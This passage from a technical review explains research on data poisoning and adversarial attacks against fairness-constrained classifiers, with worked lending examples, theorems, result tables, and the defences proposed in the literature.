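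|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds, 12 points | 10.8 (95.0%) | 12.6 (85.3%) | 19.5 (90.8%) |
| Equalized odds, 5 points | 8.2 (94.8%) | 18.5 (80.2%) | 20.7 (89.7%) |
| Demographic parity, 12 points | 17.5 (88.7%) | 19.5 (85.3%) | 24.6 (88.3%) |
| Demographic parity, 5 points | 9.5 (76.8%) | 9.9 (75.0%) | 15.9 (79.1%) |

The bottom right cell is the most worrying for a developer who monitors only accuracy, because the attack widened the gap by more than six points while accuracy went up.

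When the attacker selected genuine records, tightening the limit on equalized odds from 12 points to 5 made the attacked model less fair, while tightening the limit on demographic parity made it fairer. Van and colleagues call for theoretical analysis of how equalized odds behaves under attack. One plausible explanation is that equalized odds relies on statistics about smaller sets of people, which a few false records can distort more easily.

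### How a fairness constraint gives the attacker leverage

Suppose a lender has 10,000 records, 1,000 of them from a minority, and an attacker replaces 200 of the majority's records with false minority ones. The false records are 2% of the dataset, so they supply 2% of the terms in an ordinary training loss. But they make up a sixth of the 1,200 records now labeled as minority. A fairness constraint computes a rate for each group and compares them, giving the minority's rate as much weight as the majority's.

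Suppose the lender's model approves 40% of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. The attacker gives all 200 false applicants such strong finances that any reasonably accurate model approves them. The minority's measured approval rate is now 600 in 1,200, or 50%. To bring it back to 40%, the lender can approve only 480 minority records. The false applicants take 200 of those approvals, which leaves 280 for the 1,000 real minority applicants. The lender's figures show parity, but the real approval rates are 40% for the majority and 28% for the minority.

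An attacker needs fewer false records to distort equalized odds, because it compares rates calculated on only part of each group. If only 200 of the 1,000 real minority applicants would repay, and the attacker labels all 200 false applicants as repayers, then half of the records used to calculate the minority's true positive rate are false.

Chang and colleagues' most effective attack put most of its records in the smaller racial group with the rarer label. In their COMPAS data, this subgroup had about 150 of some 2,100 clean training records, and the attacker could add about 210. The next table shows the results when this attacker could only choose from genuine records. The gaps are for equalized odds on test data, in percentage points, averaged over 100 runs. For the model without a fairness constraint, the attack aimed only to reduce accuracy.

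| Limit on the gap in training | Gap, no attack | Gap, attacked | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 26 | 93.7% | 87.6% |
| 10 points | 11 | 29 | 94.0% | 80.6% |
| 1 point | 6 | 37 | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| 0 points | 7 | 53 | 87.4% | 71.6% |

Without an attacker, the constrained models have smaller fairness gaps than the unconstrained one. Under attack the order reverses, and the model required to be perfectly fair on its training data has twice the gap of the unconstrained model.

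Chang and colleagues also checked how the models treated the poisoned records. The unconstrained models got nearly all of them wrong, so training had in effect ignored them. Models with a one-point limit got about a fifth of them right, and nearly two-fifths when the attacker had twice as many poisoned records, but fitting these records made the models less accurate on clean ones. Under the constraint, the majority group suffered more of the damage, which is one way to make the two groups more equal.

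The COMPAS figures probably overstate the danger. An ordinary model gets only about 67% of COMPAS cases right, so Chang and colleagues kept the 60% of records that were easiest for a preliminary model to predict and gave the rest to the attacker. The attacker could then choose which hard cases to add, whereas a real training set would already contain such cases. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, they removed only 10% of the records, and selecting genuine records cut the accuracy of the model with the one-point limit from 93.8% to 91.7% at worst. Van and colleagues prepared COMPAS in the same way and ran an attack by Chang and colleagues against a different type of model. Under exact equalized odds they measured a gap of 16 points, compared with 53 in the table. The attacker's leverage appears to be real, but its size depends heavily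 on the data, the model and the attack.

### A limit that more data cannot remove

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, proved a limit on how well any training method can resist corrupted data if it has to pick one classifier from a fixed set. In their threat model, each record has probability α of being exposed to the attacker, who can replace the exposed records with anything.

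The proof can be illustrated by a lender in one of two possible worlds. Two types of applicant, X and Y, are equally rare. In one world, every X is a creditworthy member of the minority and every Y is a member of the majority who will default. In the other world, X and Y are swapped. The lender can either approve X and refuse Y, or do the reverse. The attacker adds records of X and Y as they would look in the other world, until true and false records of each type are equally frequent. The data now look the same in both worlds, so whichever rule the lender's method picks is wrong in one of them. Collecting more data does not help because the number of false records grows in proportion.

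For demographic parity, Konstantinov and Lampert show that in such cases, with a probability of at least one half, the gap exceeds that of the best available rule by at least

α / (2 · P₀ · P₁ · (1 − α)), up to a maximum of 1

where P₀ and P₁ are the minority's and the majority's shares of the population. With 2% corruption and a 10% minority, that is 11 points. If the minority is only 1% of the population, the formula reaches its maximum, and one group gets every approval while the other gets none. For equal opportunity, the rarity that matters is that of minority members with a good outcome. If they are 2% of the population, as in the lender's data, the corresponding figure is about 51 points.

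In a second pair of theorems, the lender ends up with a rule as accurate as any it could have chosen, but the attack still makes the gap in approval rates wider than necessary by α/(2P₀), or 10 points in the example. Konstantinov and Lampert worry that such a bias could go unnoticed for a long time, especially where privacy rules keep group membership out of the deployed system.

These limits are worst cases, and the proofs use sets of rules chosen to make the problem hard. A lender that is free to refuse everybody can always be perfectly fair, although it would make no loans. Konstantinov and Lampert also show that two natural training methods come within a constant factor of the limits, so an attacker cannot do much more harm than this to a lender who uses them.

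### Leaving some decisions to chance

The lender in the proof can only switch from one rule to its opposite. In *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) let the lender follow a rule most of the time and decide the remaining cases by a weighted coin toss.

In the earlier example, the false applicants raised the minority's measured approval rate to 50%. The lender can bring it down to 40% by refusing a random fifth of minority applicants. The minority makes up a tenth of the population, so this affects 2% of all applicants and lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points. For a smaller group, the attacker could distort the measured rate more, but the correction would affect fewer people, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

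Blum and colleagues prove that this works in general for demographic parity. The loss of accuracy is proportional to α, which is the best possible even without a fairness constraint. For equal opportunity, the loss is proportional to √α, so reducing the corruption a hundredfold reduces the loss only tenfold.

Randomness does not protect the lender under equalized odds. If a minority supplies 2% of the records, an attacker who can insert about as many false records can add a copy of each minority record with the opposite label. In the resulting data, every rule approves the minority's repayers and defaulters at the same rate. Equalized odds then forces the lender to approve the majority's repayers and defaulters at that same rate, which makes the model useless for everyone. In Van and colleagues' results, equalized odds was also the more fragile requirement.

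The positive results concern accuracy, and the fairness constraint still holds only on the corrupted data. In the example, random refusals leave the minority with a real approval rate of 32%, compared with 40% for the majority. Under Blum and colleagues' bound, corrupting 2% of the data can shift the measured approval rate of a group that makes up 10% of the data by up to 17 points. Randomness limits how much accuracy an attacker can destroy through a demographic parity constraint, but Konstantinov and Lampert's warning about hidden unfairness still applies.

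Random decisions also have a drawback, since two identical applicants can get different answers. *Optimal Fair Learning Robust to Adversarial Distribution Shift* suggests that a lender may need very little randomness. It studies the most accurate fair classifier for a given population. A little malicious noise can badly damage that classifier's accuracy if it has to be deterministic, but its accuracy is stable under demographic parity and equal opportunity if it can randomize, which it needs to do for at most one data point.

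The conflict between fairness and resistance to poisoning may also be specific to requirements that equalize rates between groups. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that randomized classifiers can halve the lowest error that deterministic ones can guarantee under malicious noise. With 2% corruption, the guarantee improves from about 2% to 1%. A fairness requirement called multiaccuracy, under which predictions must be right on average within each of many groups, can help produce such a classifier. One method starts with a model that satisfies multiaccuracy and has well-calibrated probabilities.

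### Why some groups are easier to poison

An attacker can also target a group when the developer has imposed no fairness constraint. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, measured how hard this is for 2,736 subgroups of the Adult dataset, such as women in clerical jobs with a particular family status. For each subgroup, they looked for the smallest number of false records that would make a linear model misclassify at least half of the subgroup.

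The amount of false data an attack needed varied widely, even between subgroups that look alike. Among women in clerical jobs, the attack on those listed as "unmarried" needed false records equal to 2% of the clean dataset, while the attack on those listed as "not in family" needed 7%. The two subgroups were of similar size, and the model trained on clean data classified both perfectly.

The best predictor of how easily a subgroup can be attacked was how much worse a model has to do on other data to get the subgroup wrong. If the decision boundary can move across the subgroup without crossing many other people, a few false records are enough. If the subgroup is surrounded by people whom the model classifies confidently, the attacker has to outweigh all of them. Subgroups whose neighbours have the opposite label are easier to attack, though Rose and colleagues still found that the difficulty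 varied widely among subgroups with similar neighbours.

A subgroup's size alone did not predict how hard it was to attack. Konstantinov and Lampert's limits get worse as a group gets smaller, but they apply to models with a group constraint, where size matters because each record has more influence on a small group's rate. Rose and colleagues' models had no such constraint, so the difficulty depended on where the subgroup lay in relation to everyone else. A developer therefore can't find the vulnerable groups by looking for the smallest ones. Checking only the gap between men and women could also miss an attack on unmarried clerical workers.

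### Defences and their costs

The usual defence against poisoning is to delete records that look abnormal. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks*, designed an attack to evade such filters. Its false records lie close to genuine records with the same label, but are unusual for the group they are assigned to. With 10% poison on the Adult dataset, one version of the attack reduced the accuracy of an undefended fair model from 81% to 77%. Adding a filter that deletes records far from their nearest neighbours lowered accuracy further, to 66%.

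Their own defence searches each combination of group and label separately. It finds the direction in which those records vary most, retrains the model without the extreme records at either end, and checks the accuracy and the gap on clean validation data. It then deletes whichever set gave the best result and repeats the search. These are the results on Adult against false records labelled as men, where the gap is the difference in true positive rates between men and women.

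| | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 3.7 points | 81.7% |
| 10% poison, no defence | 19.6 points | 79.6% |
| 10% poison, SEVER (an established filter) | 6.3 points | 77.3% |
| 10% poison, Xu and colleagues' defence | 4.8 points | 80.8% |

The defence also worked against an attack that Xu and colleagues adapted to evade it, and it did little harm when there was no attack. The improvements were smaller on COMPAS. With two groups and two labels, each round requires eight retrainings, which takes little compute for the linear models in these tests but would take a lot for a large neural network.

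The clean validation data are the harder requirement to meet. They must include group labels and enough people from the small group to measure its error rate, and developers often lack such data. The defence also relies on poisoned records looking unusual for their group. If an attacker only selects genuine records, deleting the unusual ones may remove real members of a minority.

Other defences assume a weaker attacker. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) deals with errors in the record of who belongs to which group. Applying an ordinary fairness constraint to faulty group labels can introduce bias against the real groups, so the paper's method modifies the constraint and comes with guarantees. Such methods assume that the features and outcomes are correct, as Konstantinov and Lampert point out, but the broker can falsify those too.

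Konstantinov and Lampert recommend strict data collection. The small size of minority groups suggests that this should include a cap on each supplier's share of the records within each group, and for equalized odds within each combination of group and outcome. If a lender only limits each supplier to 2% of all records, and the minority makes up 12% of them, a single supplier could still provide a sixth of the minority's records. A cap within each group could leave the lender with little data on the minority if only one supplier has much of it.

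### Outside the laboratory

In all of these experiments, researchers attacked models they had trained themselves on synthetic or public data. Solans and colleagues give hypothetical examples of real attackers, such as a developer who skews the sample used to build a tool for predicting reoffending, or a few malicious people who answer an online survey.

In some systems, an attacker could plausibly get the access they need. Rose and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, which learns from email that spammers write. A bank's loan records are much harder for an outsider to reach, and 10% of them is a lot to corrupt. An insider or a data supplier is a more plausible attacker there, and might also know enough about the model to target the smallest group.

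A real attack would be hard to recognize. Chang and colleagues note that their attacks resemble historical discrimination and selection bias, which distort training data without any attacker. If a lender finds that good applicants from one district are missing from its records, a data broker may have deliberately left them out, or earlier loan officers may have turned them away. The records alone may not show which happened, so the lender would need to know who supplied each record and how they chose it.

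## Does making a classifier fairer make it easier to fool?

A poisoner needs access to the training data, but Tran and colleagues argue that fairness can also help an attacker who only alters the inputs to a finished model. They say that training a classifier to be equally accurate for every group moves its decision boundary closer to the people it classifies, so smaller changes to an input are enough to flip its answer. They support this with a theorem about two overlapping groups and with experiments on images. The theorem holds, but it describes an unusual situation, and most of the harm in that situation would occur without any attacker.

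### Three places to draw the line

The theorem concerns a classifier that predicts −1 when its single feature, x, is below a threshold, θ, and +1 when x is above it. To keep the mathematics simple, Tran and colleagues let the true label define the group. The "narrow" group is everyone labelled −1, whose x values follow a bell curve with mean μ₋ and standard deviation 1. The "wide" group is everyone labelled +1, whose curve has a higher mean, μ₊, and a larger standard deviation, K. The two groups are equally large.

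The ordinary threshold minimizes the overall error rate. At that point, a small step to the right must correct as many mistakes in the narrow group as it creates in the wide one, which happens where the two curves cross. With φ for the standard bell curve, the condition is

φ(θ − μ₋) = (1/K) · φ((θ − μ₊)/K)

Taking logarithms turns this into a quadratic equation. If d is the distance between the means, the solution is

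θ_ordinary = μ₋ − d/(K² − 1) + K/(K² − 1) · √(2(K² − 1) ln K + d²)

The fair threshold satisfies accuracy parity exactly. Both groups have the same error rate when the line is equally many standard deviations from each mean, so θ − μ₋ = (μ₊ − θ)/K, which gives

θ_fair = μ₋ + d/(K + 1)

Subtracting one from the other leaves

θ_ordinary − θ_fair = K/(K² − 1) · (√(2(K² − 1) ln K + d²) − d)

Since K is greater than 1, its logarithm is positive and the square root is greater than d. The fair threshold is therefore always to the left of the ordinary one, closer to the centre of the narrow group.

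The robust threshold minimizes robust error against an attacker who can change x by up to ε. In the worst case, the attacker moves every member of the narrow group ε to the right and every member of the wide group ε to the left, so the robust threshold is the ordinary threshold for two groups whose means are 2ε closer together. The narrow group's curve is steeper where the two curves cross, so the crossing point moves right with it. The fair threshold is therefore furthest left, the ordinary threshold is in the middle, and the robust threshold is furthest right.

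The proof requires K and ε to be small enough that all three thresholds lie between the two means. With means of −1 and 1 and ε = 0.05, K can be at most about 6.1, and the table uses K = 5.

| | Fair | Ordinary | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | −0.67 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Error rate, narrow group | 36.9% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Error rate, wide group | 36.9% | 48.4% | 48.8% |
| Natural error, everyone | 36.9% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
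| Boundary error, everyone | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Robust error, everyone | 38.1% | 26.4% | 26.4% |

The ordinary line is far out in the tail of the narrow group, where few people are close to it, while the fair line runs through the crowded middle of that group. The share of people whose correct classification an attacker can flip therefore nearly triples, from 0.4% to 1.1%.

Tran and colleagues also prove that the fair threshold has a smaller average distance to the people it classifies than any other threshold between the two means. At the fair threshold, both groups have the same error rate e, so a share e of the narrow group and a share 1 − e of the wide group lie above it. Together these shares make up half of the whole population, so the fair threshold is the population's median, and the median of a set of numbers is the point with the smallest average distance to them.

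### How much of the harm needs an attacker?

In this example, moving from the ordinary to the fair threshold raises robust error by 11.7 percentage points. Natural error, which occurs without an attacker, accounts for 10.9 points, and only 0.7 come from correct answers that have become easier to flip. The fair classifier is slightly easier to fool, but most of the increase comes from its lower accuracy.

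Cresswell warns that fairness interventions can make the underrepresented groups they are meant to help more susceptible to attack. In the example, the other group becomes more susceptible instead. The share of answers an attacker can flip rises from 0.4% to 1.9% in the narrow group, which was well served before, and stays at about 0.4% in the wide group, which the intervention helps.

Equalizing the error rates raises the narrow group's by 33 points and lowers the wide group's by 11, which means nearly three new mistakes for each one removed. Hardly any developer would deploy such a model. A gentler intervention could stop the line at 0.36, where the gap in error rates would be 36 points instead of 45, natural error would be 26.8% and boundary error 0.6%. Tran and colleagues show that the line moves steadily left as the fairness penalty grows, so a developer can choose where to stop it.

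The robust threshold improves on the ordinary one by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. Improving fairness and improving robustness mean moving the threshold in opposite directions here, but an attack of this size gives almost no reason to move it from the ordinary one.

### When the group is not the label

The larger problem is the assumption that the group is the label. For a lender, this would make "defaulters" one group and "repayers" the other. Accuracy parity would then require the lender to approve defaulters at the same rate as it refuses repayers, which has nothing to do with sex or ethnicity. The other fairness measures make no sense here. Equalized odds requires repayers in both groups, but only one group has any. Demographic parity would require the lender to approve repayers and defaulters at the same rate.

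When each group contains both labels, whether a fairer classifier is easier to fool depends on the data and the attacker. Suppose a lender gives every applicant a score (the numbers are invented). In group A, defaulters score 0 and repayers score 6. In group B, defaulters score 4 and repayers score 10. Group B supplies a fifth of the applicants, and half of each group repays. A model trained only on group A sets the approval threshold at 3, midway between that group's two scores, and so approves every defaulter in group B. Adding data on group B moves the threshold to 5, which classifies every applicant correctly.

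| Attacker can change the score by | Robust error, line at 3 | Robust error, line at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 50% |

The fairer model is more robust against a weak attacker but much less robust against a strong one, because the new line is only one unit away from group A's repayers and group B's defaulters. This happens because the model uses one line for two groups that need different ones. With separate lines at 3 and 7, the lender would classify everyone correctly and could withstand any change smaller than 3. A model with more features might achieve the same separation without using group membership.

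### The image experiments

Tran and colleagues tested their idea on three image datasets: UTKFace, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grayscale pictures of clothing. UTKFace has more than 20,000 photographs of faces, which the models sorted by ethnicity or into nine age bins. They trained a small neural network and two larger standard designs, with increasingly strong penalties on differences in loss between groups. They attacked the models with PGD and a version of the fast gradient sign method that begins with a random step.

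As the fairness penalty grew, the gaps in accuracy narrowed, natural errors generally rose, and the average distance to the decision boundary fell. The fair models' boundary errors were up to 9% larger than those of the ordinary models. Tran and colleagues describe this as a relative increase, so a boundary error of 20% would rise to at most 21.8%. A method that gives extra weight to the groups with the highest loss led to similar results. When they combined a fairness penalty with adversarial training, stronger adversarial training increased both the distance to the boundary and the number of natural errors, while a larger fairness penalty reduced the distance.

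The distances are less reliable than the boundary errors, which come from actual attacks. The true distance is hard to calculate for a large network, so Tran and colleagues used the difference between the two highest class probabilities instead. A network that becomes less confident will score lower on this measure even if its boundary has not moved.

In the experiments, as in the theorem, the groups are the labels. On CIFAR-10, fairness means being as accurate about cats as about trucks, and on UTKFace, ethnicity or age serves as both the label and the protected group. The experiments therefore extend the theorem to large networks without relaxing its most questionable assumption. A workshop paper, *Trade-off Between Accuracy, Robustness, and Fairness of Deep Classifiers*, also treats image classes as the groups. It evened out accuracy between them by reweighting their losses and found that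 this reduced both accuracy and robustness. Najjar, Ronen and Sharif (2025), in *Sy-FAR*, complain that research on fair robustness has concentrated on settings where fairness and security matter less than they do in, for example, face recognition. Cresswell accepts the finding of Tran and colleagues, but his survey deliberately collects only harmful interactions, so his agreement adds little evidence.

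### A loss function with a ceiling

Tran and colleagues propose a remedy that changes only the loss function. Let y be the true label, −1 or +1, and f(x) the model's score, so that y · f(x) is negative when the model is wrong. The usual log-loss grows without limit as the score moves further to the wrong side. The ramp loss stops at 1:

min(1, max(0, 1 − y · f(x)))

Someone for whom y · f(x) is −1 has a log-loss of 1.3, and someone at −10 has a log-loss of 10. The ramp loss is capped at 1, so both have a ramp loss of 1. Under log-loss, a few badly misclassified people can dominate their group's average, and a fairness penalty will then move the boundary a long way to bring that average down. The cap limits their influence. In the great majority of the tests, models trained with the ramp loss were both fairer and more robust than models trained with the standard loss.

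The ramp loss can prevent the boundary from overshooting, but it cannot remove the conflict between fairness and robustness. The thresholds in the two-group example come from error rates, which already count every mistake equally, so the fair line would stay at −0.67. The ramp loss is also flat for everyone the model gets wrong, so those people contribute nothing directly to the gradient. They may be the people the fairness intervention was supposed to help.

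### Adding fairness to adversarial training

A later experiment by Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, is closer to the lender's situation. They used the Adult census data with men and women as the groups, so each group contains both high and low earners. They trained the classifier adversarially under a demographic parity budget, which limits the squared difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities of a high income. The attacker could change six numeric fields, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each.

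In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates, and attack success is the share of correct answers that the attack flipped. All figures are for models under attack, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Parity budget | Gap in favourable predictions | Balanced accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | No | 19.2 points | 71.9% | 2.4% |
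| Logistic regression | Yes | 9.2 points | 67.3% | 1.9% |
| Small neural network | No | 18.9 points | 74.2% | 3.3% |
| Small neural network | Yes | 9.6 points | 71.1% | 3.0% |

The budget halved the gap and lowered accuracy by three to five points, but it did not make correct answers easier to flip. Attack success dropped slightly, but the drops are too uncertain over three runs to count as improvements. This doesn't refute Tran and colleagues, because the fairness measure is different and every fair model also had adversarial training, which might have hidden an increase in vulnerability. Rivas and Frank say they still need to test a model trained for fairness alone. But the result does show that a developer can sometimes get both a smaller gap and resistance to attack.

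Less encouragingly, the gap closed mostly because the model predicted high incomes for fewer men. On unaltered data, the logistic regression model's rate of high-income predictions fell by 8.4 percentage points for men and rose by only about one point for women. Its true positive rate for men, meaning the share of high-income men it correctly identified, fell by 15.8 points. The gap in true positive rates went from 17 points in men's favour to 3 in women's. The tightest budget nearly eliminated the parity gap under attack, but balanced accuracy fell to 59% and women's true positive rate was 20 points higher than men's. Rivas and Frank describe much of this as levelling down, which means reaching equality mostly by making the better-off group worse off.

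### Attacks that aim at the gap

The attackers discussed so far try to make a model give wrong answers. Chai and Wang (2023), in *To Be Robust and to Be Fair*, study an attacker who alters the inputs to a trained model to widen the gap between groups.

For demographic parity, the attacker maximizes the difference between the two groups' average scores:

| average of f(x) in the advantaged group − average of f(x) in the disadvantaged group |

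Each person's score enters only one of the averages, so the attacker's best strategy is to raise the score of everyone in the advantaged group and lower the score of everyone in the disadvantaged group, using PGD within a limit on the size of the changes. Chai and Wang demonstrated this on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with a model that predicts a person's gender. On unaltered photographs, the gap in true positive rates between younger and older people was 0.03, and a developer who tested only on these would have called the model fair. A perturbation of 0.1 raised the gap to 0.86.

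The attack on fairness partly coincides with the ordinary attack on accuracy. In terms of the lender, the two attacks change people's scores like this:

| Applicant | Attack on accuracy | Attack on fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, would repay | Lowers score | Raises score |
| Advantaged, would default | Raises score | Raises score |
| Disadvantaged, would repay | Lowers score | Lowers score |
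| Disadvantaged, would default | Raises score | Lowers score |

In the second and third rows, a defence against one attack is also a defence against the other. The remaining two rows need an argument. Chai and Wang compare each person there with a similar person in the other group. Take x₁, an advantaged applicant whom the model correctly approves, and x₀, a disadvantaged applicant whom it also correctly approves. If an attack has T steps of size α, the change in x₁'s score under an attack on accuracy is at most

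ξ(x₀) + Σ √n · α · K · d(x₁, x₀), summed over the T steps

Here ξ(x₀) is the change in x₀'s score under an attack on fairness, n is the number of features, d is the distance between the two applicants at each step, and K now limits how quickly the model's gradient can change. Training against fairness attacks reduces ξ(x₀), which lowers the limit on x₁'s change. A similar theorem holds in the other direction.

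These theorems support training the two kinds of robustness together less strongly than they may seem to, so the case for it rests mainly on the experiments. A lower limit on a change does not prove that the change is smaller. The second term can also be large, because it grows with the number of features and with the distance to the nearest comparable person in the other group. For an image with 10,000 input values, √n is 100.

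Chai and Wang's fair adversarial training combines ordinary adversarial training, which uses attacks on accuracy, with a standard fairness intervention on the data, the training or the outputs. With this method, a perturbation of 0.1 on CelebA left a gap in true positive rates between groups of 0.12 to 0.15, depending on the intervention. The results for demographic parity varied a good deal between datasets.

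| Dataset | Perturbation in training | Gap, no attack | Gap, perturbation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.2 | 5 points | 6–7 points |
| CelebA | 0.1 | 4–7 points | 11–16 points |
| German | 0.01 | 2–12 points | 14–17 points |
| COMPAS | 0.005 | 5–13 points | 36–57 points |

The method worked well where the training attacks were at least as large as the test attack. On COMPAS, the training attacks were 20 times smaller than the test attack, and the model remained highly vulnerable. Chai and Wang chose the largest training perturbation at which training still converged, so increasing it may not be possible.

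Rivas and Frank found independent support for part of this. An attack aimed only at accuracy widened the demographic parity gap of an ordinary logistic regression model by 4.9 points. After adversarial training with no fairness requirement, the same attack widened it by 0.7 points. The gap on unaltered data hardly changed, falling from 19.0 to 18.5 points, so adversarial training can limit how much an attack widens a gap while leaving a large existing gap in place.

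A revised version, *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* (Chai, Jang and colleagues, 2025), keeps the claim that each kind of robustness improves the other. This is compatible with the theorem of Tran and colleagues. Tran and colleagues ask whether a fairness requirement makes accuracy easier to attack, while Chai and Wang ask whether defending accuracy makes fairness harder to attack, and the answer to both can be yes. Chai and Wang found that fairness interventions without adversarial training did not protect models from attacks on fairness.

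To attack fairness and produce a gap as large as the one on CelebA, an attacker has to alter the inputs of many people in both groups. A loan applicant, who controls only one form, could not do this. Someone who has taken over the software that prepares images or records for the model could, but they could probably also do simpler kinds of damage.

### Individual fairness as a form of robustness

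Individual fairness is much closer to robustness than group fairness is, because it too concerns small differences between inputs. Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, use the definition that Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2012. A model h is individually fair if, for every pair of people x₁ and x₂,

D_out(h(x₁), h(x₂)) ≤ D_in(x₁, x₂)

D_in measures how much the two people differ in ways that matter for the decision, and D_out measures how differently the model treats them. Suppose h gives each loan applicant a probability of approval, and D_in is 0.01 for every $1,000 of difference in income. Two applicants whose incomes differ by $3,000 can then differ by at most three percentage points in their probability of approval. If x₂ is x₁ with income overstated by $3,000, the same inequality limits the attacker's gain to three points.

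Because the two requirements have the same form, methods for one can serve the other. Yeom and Fredrikson borrow a defence against adversarial examples called randomized smoothing. The smoothed model makes many copies of an applicant's record, adds random noise to each, runs the original model on all of them, and returns the share that it approves. For a model with two possible answers, they prove that bell-curve noise with variance 1/(2πwᵢ) on feature i guarantees individual fairness under the distance

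D_in(x₁, x₂) = √(Σ wᵢ · (x₁ᵢ − x₂ᵢ)²)

A demanding standard of similarity can require so much noise that a sharp cutoff almost disappears. In the income example, the noise has a standard deviation of about $40,000. If the original model approves everyone who earns more than $50,000, the smoothed model gives someone who earns exactly $50,000 a 50% chance of approval and someone who earns $60,000 a 60% chance.

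The loss of accuracy was small in the experiments, where Yeom and Fredrikson based the distance on the features useful to a simple linear model. On four datasets, the smoothed neural networks performed about as well as logistic regression or better, with similar guarantees. At detecting seizures from recordings of brain activity, the original network was 96.6% accurate and logistic regression 82.2%. Smoothing lowered the network's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points under two of the three distances they tried. However, the method needs a lot of computation, since they used 100,000 noisy copies for each prediction.

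*FairProof* (2024) uses the same connection to certify fairness for one person at a time. It fixes the sensitive features, such as race, at one of their possible values and calculates how far the other features can move before the model's answer changes. This is an ordinary robustness problem with fewer features. It repeats the calculation for every possible value and uses the smallest distance as the certificate. If the distances for three values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, the certificate is 0.3.

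The similarity between robustness and individual fairness is limited, first because they use different distances. In robustness, the distance describes what an attacker can change, which is a question of fact, while in individual fairness it describes which differences between people ought to matter, which is a moral and political question. Two applicants who differ only in race should be at distance zero, even if race affects many of the recorded features. A model can resist every small change to a photograph and still treat two equally qualified people differently because their photographs look very different.

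A robustness certificate can provide a strong guarantee for one person and a useless one for another, as Yeom and Fredrikson point out, while individual fairness imposes the same limit everywhere. Individual fairness also doesn't require correct decisions. A classifier that refuses every loan applicant satisfies both individual fairness and demographic parity, but each refusal of someone who would have repaid counts as a mistake under robust error.

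Individual fairness applies to the smoothed model's probabilities, not to the final decisions based on them. If a lender approves everyone with a probability above 50%, two people on either side of that line get opposite decisions, however similar they are. Some people will be close to the line wherever it is, but a group fairness requirement can increase their number. In the two-group example, accuracy parity moves the line from the edge of the narrow group to its crowded middle, which raises the share of people within 0.05 of the line from 0.8% to 2.3%.

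## Does making a classifier harder to fool make it less fair?

Adversarial training minimizes the average loss on attacked inputs, which can fall a lot even if some inputs gain very little. After adversarial training, image classifiers resist attack much better on some classes of image than on others, and the least protected classes also lose the most accuracy on unaltered images. It is much less clear whether adversarial training widens gaps between groups of people, because few experiments have checked.

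### Cats and cars

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained one network on CIFAR-10 normally and another of the same design adversarially, using attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8 levels on a 0–255 brightness scale. The dataset has the same number of pictures in each class, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the differences in this table.

| Accuracy | Ordinary training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, attacked images |
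|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Frog | 94.9% | 87.4% | 48.5% |
| Deer | 93.9% | 79.2% | 25.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Average of all ten classes | 94.2% | 83.8% | 44.7% |

The ordinary network misclassified every attacked image, so adversarial training could not have made any class easier to fool. It protected images of cars far more than images of cats. The harm was to accuracy on unaltered images, which fell by 23.5 percentage points for cats and 4.3 for cars. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with a larger network, with photographs of house numbers and with other versions of adversarial training.

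They also ask whether the wider gap on unaltered images is just a by-product of lower overall accuracy. Their figures suggest that much of it is. The average error rate nearly tripled, from 5.8% to 16.2%, while the rate for cats roughly tripled and the rate for cars more than tripled. Ordinary networks with lower accuracy can have gaps just as wide. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports one that got 91.4% of cars and 62.5% of cats right, a gap of 29 points that matches the adversarially trained network's. Adversarial training still caused the loss of accuracy, but these figures suggest that recovering the accuracy would also narrow the gap.

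### Why the harder class loses

Xu and colleagues prove that a gap can widen even when average accuracy hardly falls. Like Tran and colleagues' theorem on fairness, theirs uses a narrow and a wide bell curve. Suppose the narrow class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, the wide class has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and an attacker can change the single feature by up to 1. As before, the ordinary threshold minimizes natural error and the robust threshold minimizes robust error.

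| | Ordinary threshold (−0.34) | Robust threshold (0.24) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error, narrow class | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Natural error, wide class | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| Robust error, narrow class | 25.5% | 10.8% |
| Robust error, wide class | 25.1% | 35.2% |
| Robust error, average | 25.3% | 23.0% |

The attacker pushes both classes towards the threshold. At the ordinary threshold, members of the narrow class are then about twice as dense as members of the wide class. Moving the threshold a little to the right therefore corrects about two errors on the narrow class for each new error on the wide class. An algorithm that minimizes only total error keeps moving the threshold until the densities match. Average robust error falls by 2.3 points, but the wide class's robust error rises by 10. The ordinary classifier was about equally easy to fool on both classes, whereas the robust one fails three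 times as often on the wide class as on the narrow one.

In this example the narrow class becomes more accurate on unaltered inputs, but in the CIFAR-10 experiment every class lost accuracy. Xu and colleagues account for this by adding many faint features to the example. Each feature helps classification a little, but an attacker can reverse it with a change smaller than the permitted limit. A robust classifier has to ignore these features, so both classes lose accuracy, and the wide class loses more.

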